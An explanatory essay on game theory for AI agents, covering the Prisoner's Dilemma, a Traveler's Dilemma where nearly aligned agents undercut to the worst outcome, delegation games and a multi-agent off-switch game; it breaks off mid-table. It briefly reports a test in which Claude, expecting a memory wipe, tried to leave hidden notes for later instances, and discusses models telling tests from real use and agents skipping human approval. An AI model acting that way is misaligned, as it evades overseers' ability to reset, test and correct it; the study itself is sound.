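# How AI agents differ from humans in cooperation problems, and why aligning each agent may not be enough

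## Cooperation problems and the ways AI agents differ from people

In a cooperation problem, every participant does better if all cooperate than if none do, yet each has a reason not to cooperate. In an arms race, for example, every state may prefer that all disarm but still prefer to keep its own weapons whatever the others do. Researchers have studied such problems since the mid-twentieth century using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They have nearly always had in mind people, or firms and states made up of people.

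AI agents now face cooperation problems too. An AI agent is a software system that accepts an instruction from a person or organisation, its principal, and carries it out over many steps with little supervision. It may shop, trade, negotiate or write code. Most current agents run on a large language model. When agents with different principals meet, they face the same sort of cooperation problem that their principals would. But unlike with people, whoever holds an agent's files can copy it, read its code, run it in a simulation or wipe its memory, and each of these possibilities can change the outcome that game theory predicts.

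This matters for AI safety because giving each agent good goals may not be enough. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, describe a game in which two agents each have almost exactly humanity's goals, yet the only stable outcome is terrible.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists describe a situation by listing the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff in every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome meets that player's own goals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a cooperation problem, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell below is the payoff of the player who picks the row.

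| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose you pick the row. Defecting gets you 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. You do better by defecting either way, so you don't need to guess what they will do. Game theorists call cooperation dominated here because an alternative does better whatever the other player does. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

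A Nash equilibrium (or simply an equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting, so those outcomes are not equilibria either. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Yet it is also the only outcome in the table that allows a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. If both players switched to cooperation together, each payoff would rise from 1 to 3.

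Players with purely charitable aims can face the same problem. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to give away. Both value the fight against global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each also values clean streets in its own town at 3 units per dollar, and we assume it doesn't care about the other's town. If both give to the climate, the combined $20,000 is worth 40,000 units to each fund. If both clean their own streets, each gets only 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. These values are in the same order as those in the table, so each fund does better by cleaning its own streets whatever the other does, and both end up with 30,000 instead of 40,000.

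The argument for defecting assumes that the other player's choice stays fixed when you change your own. That seems reasonable for two strangers in separate rooms. It is much less obvious for two agents that use the same software to decide, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* Causal and evidential decision theory, two rival accounts of rational choice, differ on what a rational player should do in that case. The standard analysis also assumes that neither player can inspect the other beforehand. Both assumptions are usually safe for people, which may be why they are rarely noticed.

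### Two meanings of alignment

AI researchers call an agent aligned when its goals match those of the people it should serve. "The people it should serve" can mean humanity as a whole or one principal, and the difference matters a good deal for cooperation problems.

If two agents both had exactly humanity's goals, their payoffs would be equal in every outcome. Neither could gain by making the other worse off, so they would never face a Prisoner's Dilemma. They could still fail by getting in each other's way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this miscoordination and reserves "conflict" for agents whose goals differ. However, exact agreement would be hard for any training method to achieve, and Conitzer and Oesterheld use the Traveler's Dilemma to show that small differences in goals can do great damage.

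Hammond and colleagues treat it as a basic fact of the field that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict between those actors. A perfectly loyal agent for a buyer and a perfectly loyal agent for a seller will still seek different prices. Customers also tend to want this kind of loyalty. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car whose owner expects it to put her safety above that of other people. He cites earlier work suggesting that few people would buy a car that did otherwise, so "selfish" cars might save more lives overall by getting a safer technology onto the road. If that is right, a developer who cares about humanity may have reason to build agents that each serve one person.

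Cooperation between agents can harm others. Sellers who agree to keep prices high are cooperating, but their customers pay more. Cooperation that harms people outside the arrangement, or goes against what they want, is usually called collusion.

### What people rely on

People cooperate far more often than the payoffs alone would suggest. In laboratory games where one player hands money to another who is free to keep it, most people hand some over and most get some back. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that players may worry about meeting their partner again or about how others will judge them, or may feel that keeping the money is wrong. Outside the laboratory, much cooperation depends on law and institutions. In their survey *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe how firms rely on formal contracts and on informal understandings, where shared norms cover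 situations the contracts did not foresee. These arrangements depend on legal identity. A court can enforce a contract, and a trading partner can look up a record of past conduct, only if the person who signed can later be identified as the same person.

AI agents have little of this so far. Hadfield and Koh find that the identity and registration systems are missing, and they warn that without sturdy records an agent might erase or falsify its own history. Without such supports, current language models also seem unlikely to cooperate with a stranger they meet only once. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma and told them nothing about the other player. Eight defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. One remedy is to build for agents the supports that people have, and another is to use what agents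 have and people lack.

### How an AI agent's situation differs

Conitzer set out the second approach in a 2019 paper. Economists and AI researchers had usually taken an agent's identity, beliefs and preferences as given, but Conitzer observed that the designer of an AI system has to decide all of them, including where one agent stops and the next begins. A fleet of cars that pool their data and receive the same software updates could count as one agent or as thousands. His 2023 paper with Oesterheld turned this into a research agenda for cooperation, ranging from methods that also suit people, such as repeated play, to methods that seem far-fetched for people but may suit software. The two trace the idea of programs that read one another back to work from the 1980s. In his lecture slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer asks what you should do if you knew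 that others could read your code, or that your opponent was running the same code as you. By 2025 these questions had reached economics. Hadfield and Koh include reading source code and controlling one's own memory among the strategic features that distinguish AI agents. They add that an agent's preferences may change in the middle of a game, through its own choice or through reprogramming.

**Copying.** In Conitzer's example, two self-driving cars of the same make approach each other, and each can drive aggressively or defensively. Driving aggressively is the dominant action, though both would do better if both drove defensively. The cars run the same algorithm, so they are sure to act the same way. Almost no one has ever been in that position, but it is normal for software. It also makes the business profitable, because a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions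 of running instances.

Today's agents fit this description, but mostly as near-copies. An exact copy of a language-model agent needs the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions, a combination Kundu and colleagues judge to be rare. Two agents working for different people will almost always have different instructions, but they can still behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from the company that makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on one model set out to write a computer game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. The company expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and makers, but still much less than among people.

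**Reading code.** Suppose AI systems manage the two charitable funds, and donors insist on open-source software so they can see how it spends their money. Each fund's system can then read the other's program before it decides, and could make its climate donation depend on what it finds.

This holds only in part for language models. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but they are billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them how the model will act in a given deal. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that code reading had found no practical use. Even short, ordinary programs are hard to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code, but analysing that code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Language models have since made another approach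 possible, because they can write a small program to play on their behalf and read the one their opponent wrote. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests this approach. The agents in these games can read the submitted program, but the model that wrote it remains opaque.

**Simulation.** Unlike a human trader, an AI agent can be copied and run in a simulation, even by someone who does not understand its program. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a stock exchange where some trading strategy makes money for its user but harms the market, and regulators find the strategy hard to spot. The regulators run copies of the trading agents in a simulated exchange, where their behaviour is easier to see, and fine the owners of those that misbehave.

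Developers already do something close to simulating an agent when they test a model in a made-up environment before release. But Hammond and colleagues reported in 2025 that researchers had yet to use real strategic agents to study one agent simulating another just before a deal. An obvious obstacle is that, although anyone can query a popular model, the other side's instructions and private notes are usually secret. Without them, a simulation may show how a similar agent would behave rather than how the actual agent will.

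**Erasing memory.** Experimenters cannot make human players forget a chosen fact, and Conitzer remarks that it would often be wrong to try, but the designer of an AI system can decide what the system remembers. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors. People will be reluctant to tell it their HIV status unless it deletes what it learns about everyone it turns down. Game theorists say that an agent has imperfect recall when it no longer has information it once had. The most important case for cooperation is an agent that cannot remember whether it has faced its current decision before.

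It is hard to prove that an AI agent has forgotten something, even though deleting the memory is easy. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the software around it stores a record, but an outsider cannot see whether the operator has stored one. *Conditional Recall* (2025) raises this objection and proposes secure hardware as an answer. A sealed part of a chip can run the agent and give outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program ran, including the step that deletes the memory. Agents may also try to avoid forgetting. Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test in which Claude, expecting a memory wipe, tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself.

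An AI agent that others copy, simulate or reset may be unable to tell where or when it is running. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe an AI product that half of all households install on one device and the other half on two. A running copy must then judge how likely it is to be the only one in its house. Philosophers call such a judgment a self-locating belief, since it concerns the agent's own place in the world and not only what the world is like. The same problem arises in safety testing. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats an AI that cannot tell a test from real use as a player with imperfect recall, because once deployed, it does not know that it has already been tested.

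AI models can often tell tests from real use when asked, so Hadfield and Koh's (2025) claim that AI agents would be unable to distinguish the laboratory from the real world for the foreseeable future already looks too strong. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They measured roughly how often a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest release did best in each of the three commercial families. However, a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted, and even the best model ranked about one pair in nine the wrong way round. An agent of this kind still has some reason to wonder whether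 it is in a simulation, though less than the theory usually assumes, and that reason has been getting weaker with each new release.

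## Why nearly aligned agents can reach the worst outcome

Well-meaning agents can fail badly together without any copying, code reading or simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each agent chooses the quality of its half, a whole number from 0 to 7, without seeing the other's choice. The service is only as good as its weaker half, so its overall quality, q, is the lower of the two numbers. Humanity wants q to be as high as possible but makes no choices in the game.

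Each agent wants almost the same thing. Its payoff is q, plus a bonus ε (epsilon) if it chose the lower number. If the two numbers are equal, each gets half the bonus. In the worked example, ε is 4.

### From 7 down to 0

Suppose both agents choose 7. Each gets 7 + 2 = 9. If one of them drops to 6, q falls to 6, but that agent now gets the whole bonus and its payoff rises to 10. The agent still at 7 gets only 6. It would do better to match its partner at 6, for a payoff of 8, and better still to go down to 5, for a payoff of 9. The same temptation exists at every level above 0:

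| Both agents choose | Payoff to each | Payoff to an agent that goes one lower alone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | (no lower number) |

The undercutting stops at 0, because an agent that moves up alone from there loses its half of the bonus and gets nothing. So each agent ends up with 2 when it could have had 9, and humanity gets the worst service possible.

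No other outcome is stable. If the two numbers differ, the agent with the higher number gets no bonus, but it could get half the bonus by matching the lower number, without changing q. If the numbers are equal and above 0, either agent gains 1 by going one lower. Choosing at random isn't stable either, because an agent that sometimes picks the highest number in use would do better never to pick it.

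Unlike defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing 0 is a poor reply to most numbers. If your partner picks 7, choosing 0 gets you 4 and choosing 6 gets you 10. You arrive at 0 only by reasoning about how your partner thinks. Choosing 7 is never better than choosing 6 and is sometimes worse, so a rational agent won't choose 7. If you know that your partner is rational, you can rule out 7 for them too, and 6 is then never better than 5 and is sometimes worse. Seven rounds of this reasoning leave only 0, but each round requires you to be sure of one more thing about what your partner believes.

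The game is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu devised in 1994. In his Scientific American essay *The Traveler's Dilemma*, Basu imagines that an airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travellers, Lucy and Pete. Each writes down a price from $2 to $100. The airline pays both the lower price, then adds $2 for the person who wrote it and takes $2 from the other. If they write the same price, both get it. Lucy and Pete can reason their way from $100 down to $2, just as the two agents go from 7 to 0.

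Conitzer and Oesterheld's payoffs follow the same pattern. Subtracting 2 from every payoff changes nobody's preferences and leaves the lower agent with q + 2, the higher one with q − 2, and agents that tie with q. A bonus of ε is therefore equivalent to a reward and penalty of ε/2 in Basu's version, so experiments on his game are relevant to theirs.

### How small the bonus can be

A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, so an agent with these payoffs doesn't seem almost perfectly aligned. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out in a footnote that with more quality levels, the alignment can be as close to perfect as you like.

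The reason is simple arithmetic. Let s be the distance between neighbouring quality levels. An agent that undercuts a tie by one step loses s in quality and gains the other half of the bonus, ε/2. Undercutting therefore pays when ε/2 is greater than s, or

ε > 2s.

In the worked example s is 1, so any bonus above 2 is enough to make undercutting worthwhile. If the agents can instead choose quality in hundredths, s is 0.01 and a bonus of 0.04 is enough. When both agents choose 7, each gets 7.02, but an agent that drops to 6.99 gets 7.03. The undercutting continues for 700 steps, until both agents choose 0 and each gets 0.02. Yet neither agent's payoff ever differs from q by more than 0.04.

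A single agent with the same goals, in charge of both halves, would set its own half to 6.99 and the other to 7, and humanity would lose only 0.01. If an agent values every outcome at between q and q + ε, where q is that outcome's value to humanity, the outcome it likes best can be at most ε worse for humanity than the best one, because the agent would value anything worse less than humanity's best outcome. This guarantee fails with two agents. Each undercut reduces humanity's payoff by only 0.01, but it gives the other agent a reason to undercut in turn.

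The collapse also requires both agents to want the bonus. Suppose the first has a bonus of 4, on the original scale, and the second cares only about q. No choice is ever better for the second agent than 7. The first then chooses 6, neither gains by changing its choice, and humanity gets 6. Worse equilibria exist, but the second agent has no reason to aim for one.

### What perfect alignment would change

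If ε is 0, both agents' payoffs are simply q, and every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. Take 3 and 3. An agent that goes up alone leaves q at 3, and an agent that goes down lowers it. The same reasoning applies at 7 and at 0. Perfect alignment makes the best outcome stable, but the worst one remains stable too. (A bonus below 2s has the same effect, so alignment doesn't have to be perfect for the best outcome to be stable.)

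In this bare version, the bad equilibria aren't much of a threat. Choosing 7 can't hurt, so an agent should choose it if there is any chance that its partner will choose high. The threat is more serious if quality uses up resources. Suppose each unit of quality in either half uses resources worth 0.25, and both agents count all the resources used, as humanity would. Two agents at 7 produce a net value of 7 − 3.5 = 3.5, while two agents at 0 produce nothing. But an agent that goes from 0 to 7 alone wastes 1.75 and improves nothing. If it expects its partner to choose either 0 or 7, it should choose 7 only if it thinks the chance of a 7 is better than one in four. Two agents with identical, entirely benevolent goals could therefore stay at 0 because each doubts that the other will choose 7.

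People do get stuck in this way. *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* (Iyer, Reyes and Killingback, 2014) describes a similar game in which two firms make the parts of one product, and the worse part limits what the product earns. Here each firm pays only for its own effort. In an experiment the paper cites, people chose effort levels from 110 to 170. Most chose close to 170 when effort was cheap, but the minimum when it was expensive. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, also regularly missed the better equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, a simple game of this kind with one good and one bad equilibrium.

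### Close in value, different in incentives

You could object that the agents in the example don't count as nearly aligned. Each has one decision to make, and at every tie it prefers the option humanity likes less.

Whether these agents count as nearly aligned depends on whether you measure how they rate outcomes or how they choose between them. In the fine-grained version, an agent's ratings would match humanity's to within 0.04, which looks excellent, but asking it to choose between two neighbouring outcomes would immediately reveal the fault. Equilibria depend on these choices, because an agent undercuts whenever it gains by doing so, however small the gain.

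This is a reason to take the example seriously, since a training method that gets an agent's values roughly right will be least reliable on differences of a hundredth. However, the whole scale collapses only if the errors also follow a pattern. A tie is stable at any level where neither agent gains by undercutting. If the errors in the agents' goals were random, the agents could probably settle at some high level where this is true. For the whole scale to collapse, both agents must be pulled in the same direction at all 700 steps. That would be a strange coincidence if the agents were unrelated, but much less strange if one developer had trained both in the same way.

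### How people play

Basu devised the game partly because he doubted that anyone would play it as theory predicts. Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt published the best-known test in 1999, and Basu's Scientific American essay describes it. Economics students at the University of Virginia received $6 for taking part and kept whatever they won. They claimed between 80 and 200 cents, and the experimenters varied the reward and penalty from 5 to 80 cents. In every case, the only equilibrium is for both players to claim 80 cents. But the average claim was 180 cents when the reward was 5 cents, and 120 when it was 80. Over repeated games, claims fell towards 80 when the reward was large and rose towards 200 when it was small.

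Goeree and Holt found an even sharper contrast in 2001, with 50 people, claims from 180 to 300, and a reward of either 180 or 5. According to Iyer and colleagues, nearly 80% chose the minimum claim when the reward was large, and roughly as many chose the maximum when it was small.

Game theorists also tend to choose high numbers in this game, so poor logic alone doesn't explain the choice. In 2002, Tilman Becker, Michael Carter and Jörg Naeve had 51 members of the Game Theory Society play Basu's original version against one another. Of the 45 who named a single number, three chose 2 and 33 chose 95 or more. The experimenters drew one player at random and paid them 20 times their average payoff of $85, or $1,700.

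Basu suggests that some players don't want to let a fellow traveller down, but a selfish player can also have good reason to claim a high number. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) explains Goeree and Holt's results by regret, the amount a player misses out on by not making the best reply. With a reward of 5, a player who claims 180 may miss out on as much as 119, while one who claims 300 can miss out on at most 9. With a reward of 180, the maximum regret from claiming 180 is still 119, but the maximum from claiming 300 rises to 359. A player who can't predict the other's claim and wants to avoid a large regret will therefore claim a high number when the reward is 5 and a low one when it is 180.

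Unpredictability seems to be the central issue. In Scientific American, Basu blames the clash between logic and intuition on the assumption that everyone is rational, knows that everyone else is, and so on without end. Real players can't be sure of this. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) includes an experiment, co-written by David Freeman, which found that people differ in how far they reason, so a player who follows the reasoning to its end will often be wrong about the others.

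A player's own temptation also seems to matter more than the other player's. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca changed the two players' rewards and penalties separately. When both players' rewards and penalties changed together, the change in a player's own accounted for the whole effect on that player's claims.

These results count against the most alarming version of the argument. A very small bonus makes the agents nearly aligned, and people choose high numbers when the bonus is small. The smallest reward in the 1999 experiment was about 4% of the range of claims, compared with about 0.3% in the fine-grained version of Conitzer and Oesterheld's game. People in the agents' places would probably provide a very good service.

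### Whether trained agents would go lower

Conitzer and Oesterheld expect AI agents to behave differently. They write that typical learning algorithms that use only the learner's own payoff would converge to 0. Such algorithms shift an agent's behaviour towards the choices that have given it the highest payoffs. If both agents choose 7, each will sooner or later try 6 and get a higher payoff. Once both choose 6, the same happens with 5, and so on down to 0.

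Models of evolution give some support to this prediction. In the simplest one, strategies that earn more become more common, and Iyer and colleagues note that the lowest claim always takes over, whatever the size of the reward. Adding random mutation can reverse this result, as Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues (2022) show in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma*. On Basu's original scale, with a mutation probability of 0.7, the most common claim was 96. High claims do well there because they often meet other high claims. In a second model, stronger selection pushed claims back down unless mutations were frequent and large. A mutation rate of 0.7 is far more randomness than anyone would want in a finished product, so a heavily optimised agent is probably closer to the simplest model, where the lowest claim takes over.

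Learners between these extremes behave rather like people. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) models learners of limited sophistication who choose claims from 80 to 200. They claim less as the penalty rises, and 80 becomes their most common claim once the penalty passes 40.

Even a good learning algorithm may take a very long time to reach the bottom. Wu, Xu and Yao (2021), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, studied games that players can solve by ruling out bad actions one after another. They proved that a large family of standard algorithms can need exponentially many rounds to finish. This is partly because the algorithms give old results too much weight, so an action that scored well while the other player was choosing high still looks good after the other player has moved down. Wu and colleagues then built an algorithm that gradually reduces the weight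 of old results, and it finished far sooner.

The proof concerns a specially constructed family of games, and the Traveler's Dilemma may be easier. But the problem matters here because closer alignment requires a finer scale, which means more steps. Two agents with a bonus of 4 need seven steps to reach 0, while two with a bonus of 0.04 need 700. Training might well end before the better-aligned pair got close to 0.

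However, agents that can reason can work out the equilibrium in advance instead of learning it by trial and error. Tewolde and colleagues found that the newer language models they tested nearly always chose low in a small Traveler's Dilemma. Many people might have chosen low too, because the models had instructions to maximise their own points and the reward was 2 on a scale of only 2 to 5.

What an agent learns also depends on its partners. An agent that trains against people will learn that choosing high numbers scores well, because people choose them too. The risk of reaching the worst outcome is greatest when strong optimisers train against each other, or when each agent is confident that its partner will reason exactly as it does.

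### Agents that follow rules

So far each agent has chosen whatever gives it the highest payoff, but developers can also train an agent to follow rules of conduct. An agent whose rule is to do its own part as well as it can will choose 7 without working out what its partner will do. Two such agents give humanity a service of quality 7. Even one such agent makes a large difference, because a partner that wants the bonus does best by choosing 6.

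In game theory, payoffs cover everything an agent cares about, so the rule changes the payoffs. If the agent dislikes breaking the rule enough, it no longer gains by undercutting and is playing a different game. But even a small change can be enough to avoid the worst outcome. In the fine-grained version, an agent gains only 0.01 by undercutting a tie, so it will stay at 7 if breaking the rule matters more to it than that.

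Whether the rule would last is less clear. An agent that sticks to 7 while its partner chooses 6 gets a payoff of 6, and its partner gets 10. If a training process or a market keeps the agents with the highest payoffs, the rule-followers will disappear. Tewolde and colleagues similarly worry that training language models to be moral works only if developers and users choose to do it, and that optimisation in one-off games of this kind tends to produce defection.

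But that pressure exists only if someone rewards the agents for a payoff that includes the bonus. A developer who could reward them for q alone would put no pressure on the rule, but would hardly have needed it. Rules help most when the developer can't remove the bonus from the agents' goals but can stop training before it wears the rule away.

### Possible, but how likely?

The example proves that limiting the gap between each agent's goals and humanity's can't by itself guarantee that the agents will do well together, however tight the limit is. Conitzer and Oesterheld don't estimate how often agents will face such a game.

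We can learn little about nearly aligned agents from real accidents between automated systems. In a talk about the paper, Conitzer described two Amazon booksellers who set prices by algorithm. One always charged slightly less than the other, and the other charged about 1.27 times the first one's price, so the price of a book on fly genetics climbed to roughly $24 million. Simple programs can interact in absurd ways, but nobody had tried to align these programs with anything.

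The collapse in the example also depends on an unusual kind of bonus, which an agent gets for doing less than the other agent, however small the difference. An agent that merely disliked effort would not cause the collapse. If each unit of quality lowered its maker's payoff by 0.25, an agent that dropped from 7 to 6 would save 0.25 and lose 1, so both would stay at 7.

A tiny bonus like this can ruin the service only if whoever awards it can detect similarly tiny differences in quality. Iyer and colleagues point out that a payoff can jump suddenly only in a world without errors. Suppose the awarder sometimes misjudges which agent chose lower, and the lower agent's chance of winning rises steadily from one half at a tie to certainty when the gap reaches w. An agent that undercuts by a small amount d then gains εd/(2w) in expected bonus and loses d in quality, so undercutting benefits it only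 if ε is greater than 2w. This is the earlier condition with w in place of s.

Some markets reward differences this small. If a shopping site sends every buyer to the cheapest seller, a seller can win every sale by charging a cent less than the others. Basu mentions that theorists have tried to use his game to understand price wars. This kind of undercutting benefits customers. It would be harmful if agents were rewarded just as strongly for doing slightly worse work. A company could create such a reward by accident if it ranked its agents by running cost and kept only the cheaper of each pair.

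## Agents that each serve a different person or company

The agents in the quality-choice game each wanted almost exactly what humanity wants. Most commercial agents are instead meant to serve one customer. Even if every agent wants exactly what its customer wants, the customers' interests still conflict in places, so every customer may end up worse off than necessary.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a mathematical model of agents that each serve a different person or company, called a principal. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Every outcome has a payoff for each agent and a separate payoff for each principal, because an agent's goals may differ from its principal's.

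The principals can lose out through a failure of control, when an agent doesn't act as its principal would want, or through a failure of cooperation, when the agents work badly together. In both cases the cause may be what the agents want or how well they pursue it:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Does the agent want what its principal wants? | Does the agent choose well, given what the others do? |
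| **Cooperation** | Do the agents want the same things as each other? | Do the agents do well as a group? |

Sourbut and colleagues turn each question into a score, with 1 as the best.

- **Individual alignment** compares the payoffs of one agent and its principal. Multiplying all of someone's payoffs by ten, or adding five to each, doesn't change what they prefer, so the method first puts both sets of payoffs on a common scale. The score is 1 minus half the distance between them. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.
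- **Individual capability** holds the other agents' behaviour fixed and looks at the worst and best payoffs the agent could have got. An agent that gets nine-tenths of the way from worst to best scores 0.9.
- **Collective alignment** compares each agent with an imaginary one that wants the highest total payoff for the group. Agents with more at stake count for more.
- **Collective capability** measures how far the agents get from their worst equilibrium, which scores 0, towards the highest average payoff they could reach, which scores 1. (The definition also allows for agents that make individual mistakes.)

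### Perfect control, worse journeys

The paper's running example has two self-driving cars that each choose between the autobahn and a road along the beachfront. The autobahn is worth 6 and the beachfront 2, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Suppose the passengers want exactly what their cars want:

| | Other car takes autobahn | Other car takes beachfront |
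|---|---|---|
| **Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The autobahn is better for your car whatever the other does, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars had taken different roads, the passengers would have got 6 and 2, an average of 4. The average is therefore 1 lower than it could have been, even though both cars score perfectly on individual alignment and individual capability. Their collective capability is 0, because they do no better than the only equilibrium. Their collective alignment is about 0.35, using the version of the measure from Sourbut and colleagues' experiments.

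Sending one car to the beachfront would leave its passenger worse off, with 2 instead of 3. But both passengers would gain on average if the cars tossed one coin to decide which of them takes the autobahn, since each passenger could then expect 4. If each car randomised separately, they would sometimes pick the same road, and each passenger could expect at most 3.2.

The main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' loss, meaning the gap between the best average payoff they could have had and the one they get. In simplified form:

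loss ≤ misalignment + r × [mistakes + (1 − C) × (best − worst equilibrium)] + remainder

The misalignment term grows as the agents' goals move away from their principals'. "Mistakes" is the average payoff the agents could lose by choosing badly as individuals. C is collective capability, and the bracket after it is the gap between the agents' best possible average payoff and their average payoff in the worst equilibrium. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. For the two cars, misalignment, mistakes and the remainder are all 0, and r is 1. The limit is (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose.

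The remainder can matter when the agents' payoffs don't all convert to their principals' payoffs at the same rate. Suppose one car's payoffs are ten times its passenger's, while the other car's equal its passenger's. The first car has the same preferences as its passenger, so it still counts as perfectly aligned. But if the two cars worked together to maximise the sum of their own payoffs, they would take 5 from the second passenger's payoff to add 1 to the first's. Even perfect scores for control and for collective capability guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

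No amount of cooperation can give both passengers an empty autobahn, which would be worth 6 to each. The gap between 6 and 4 exists because the passengers want the same road. A second result shows that this gap shrinks towards 0 as collective alignment approaches 1.

Even when each principal controls its agent perfectly, the loss can be much larger than 1. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets 100 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 101 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Two perfectly controlled agents defect, so each principal gets 1 instead of 100, a loss of 99 where the payoffs span a range of 101. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come as close to the whole range as you like, even when the agents' preferences are almost identical, as in the quality-choice game.

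These are worst cases. To see what happens more generally, the researchers generated random games with about ten outcomes, held three of the scores at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The principals did better as any of the four scores rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to the ease of coordinating in such small games.

The theorem shows where a loss comes from, but not how to prevent it. Collective capability depends only on how well the agents do, whether they use promises, shared norms or something more unusual. It is also hard to measure. You can learn little about how an agent will do in a group by watching it work alone, and if a group always behaves the same way, you may never see the better outcome it missed.

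### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. To show that agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as American rules require, and another to move left, as Indian rules require. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models without this training failed in only 2.

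In this scheme, conflict means any outcome between agents with different goals that they could have improved on without making any of them worse off. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and let its user decide later which to keep. This is convenient for one user, but if everyone's assistant did it, nobody would be able to book.

Hammond and colleagues give an example of collusion. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed.

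More capable agents should be better at avoiding miscoordination. If they share a goal and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since none has a reason to lie. But greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse, because the agents would be better at pursuing the interests that cause them. Protecting against one may also encourage the other. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, suggests that training agents to resist exploitation may lead to conflict, while training them to defer to one another may lead to collusion.

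### When agents stop waiting for approval

A group of agents can also lack a safety property that each of its members has. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model called the off-switch game to show that an agent's own goals may give it a reason to be corrigible. In the game, the agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. It wants what the human wants but isn't sure whether the action would be good. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is at least as good as acting, because the human will stop the action only if it is harmful.

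If the human makes mistakes, the agent will wait for the human's approval only if it is unsure enough about the action's value. Suppose its estimate of that value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how error-prone the human is. With a β of 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. The agent prefers to wait if μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β), which is between −0.5 and 0.5 when σ and β are both 1.

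In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked what happens when there are two such agents. In their example, a firm has two possible advertising campaigns, each run by a different agent, and one marketing manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and earns 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent thinks its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48.

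If the other campaign is certain not to run, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. But when both campaigns are possible, their expected payoffs are as follows, each by its own estimates:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

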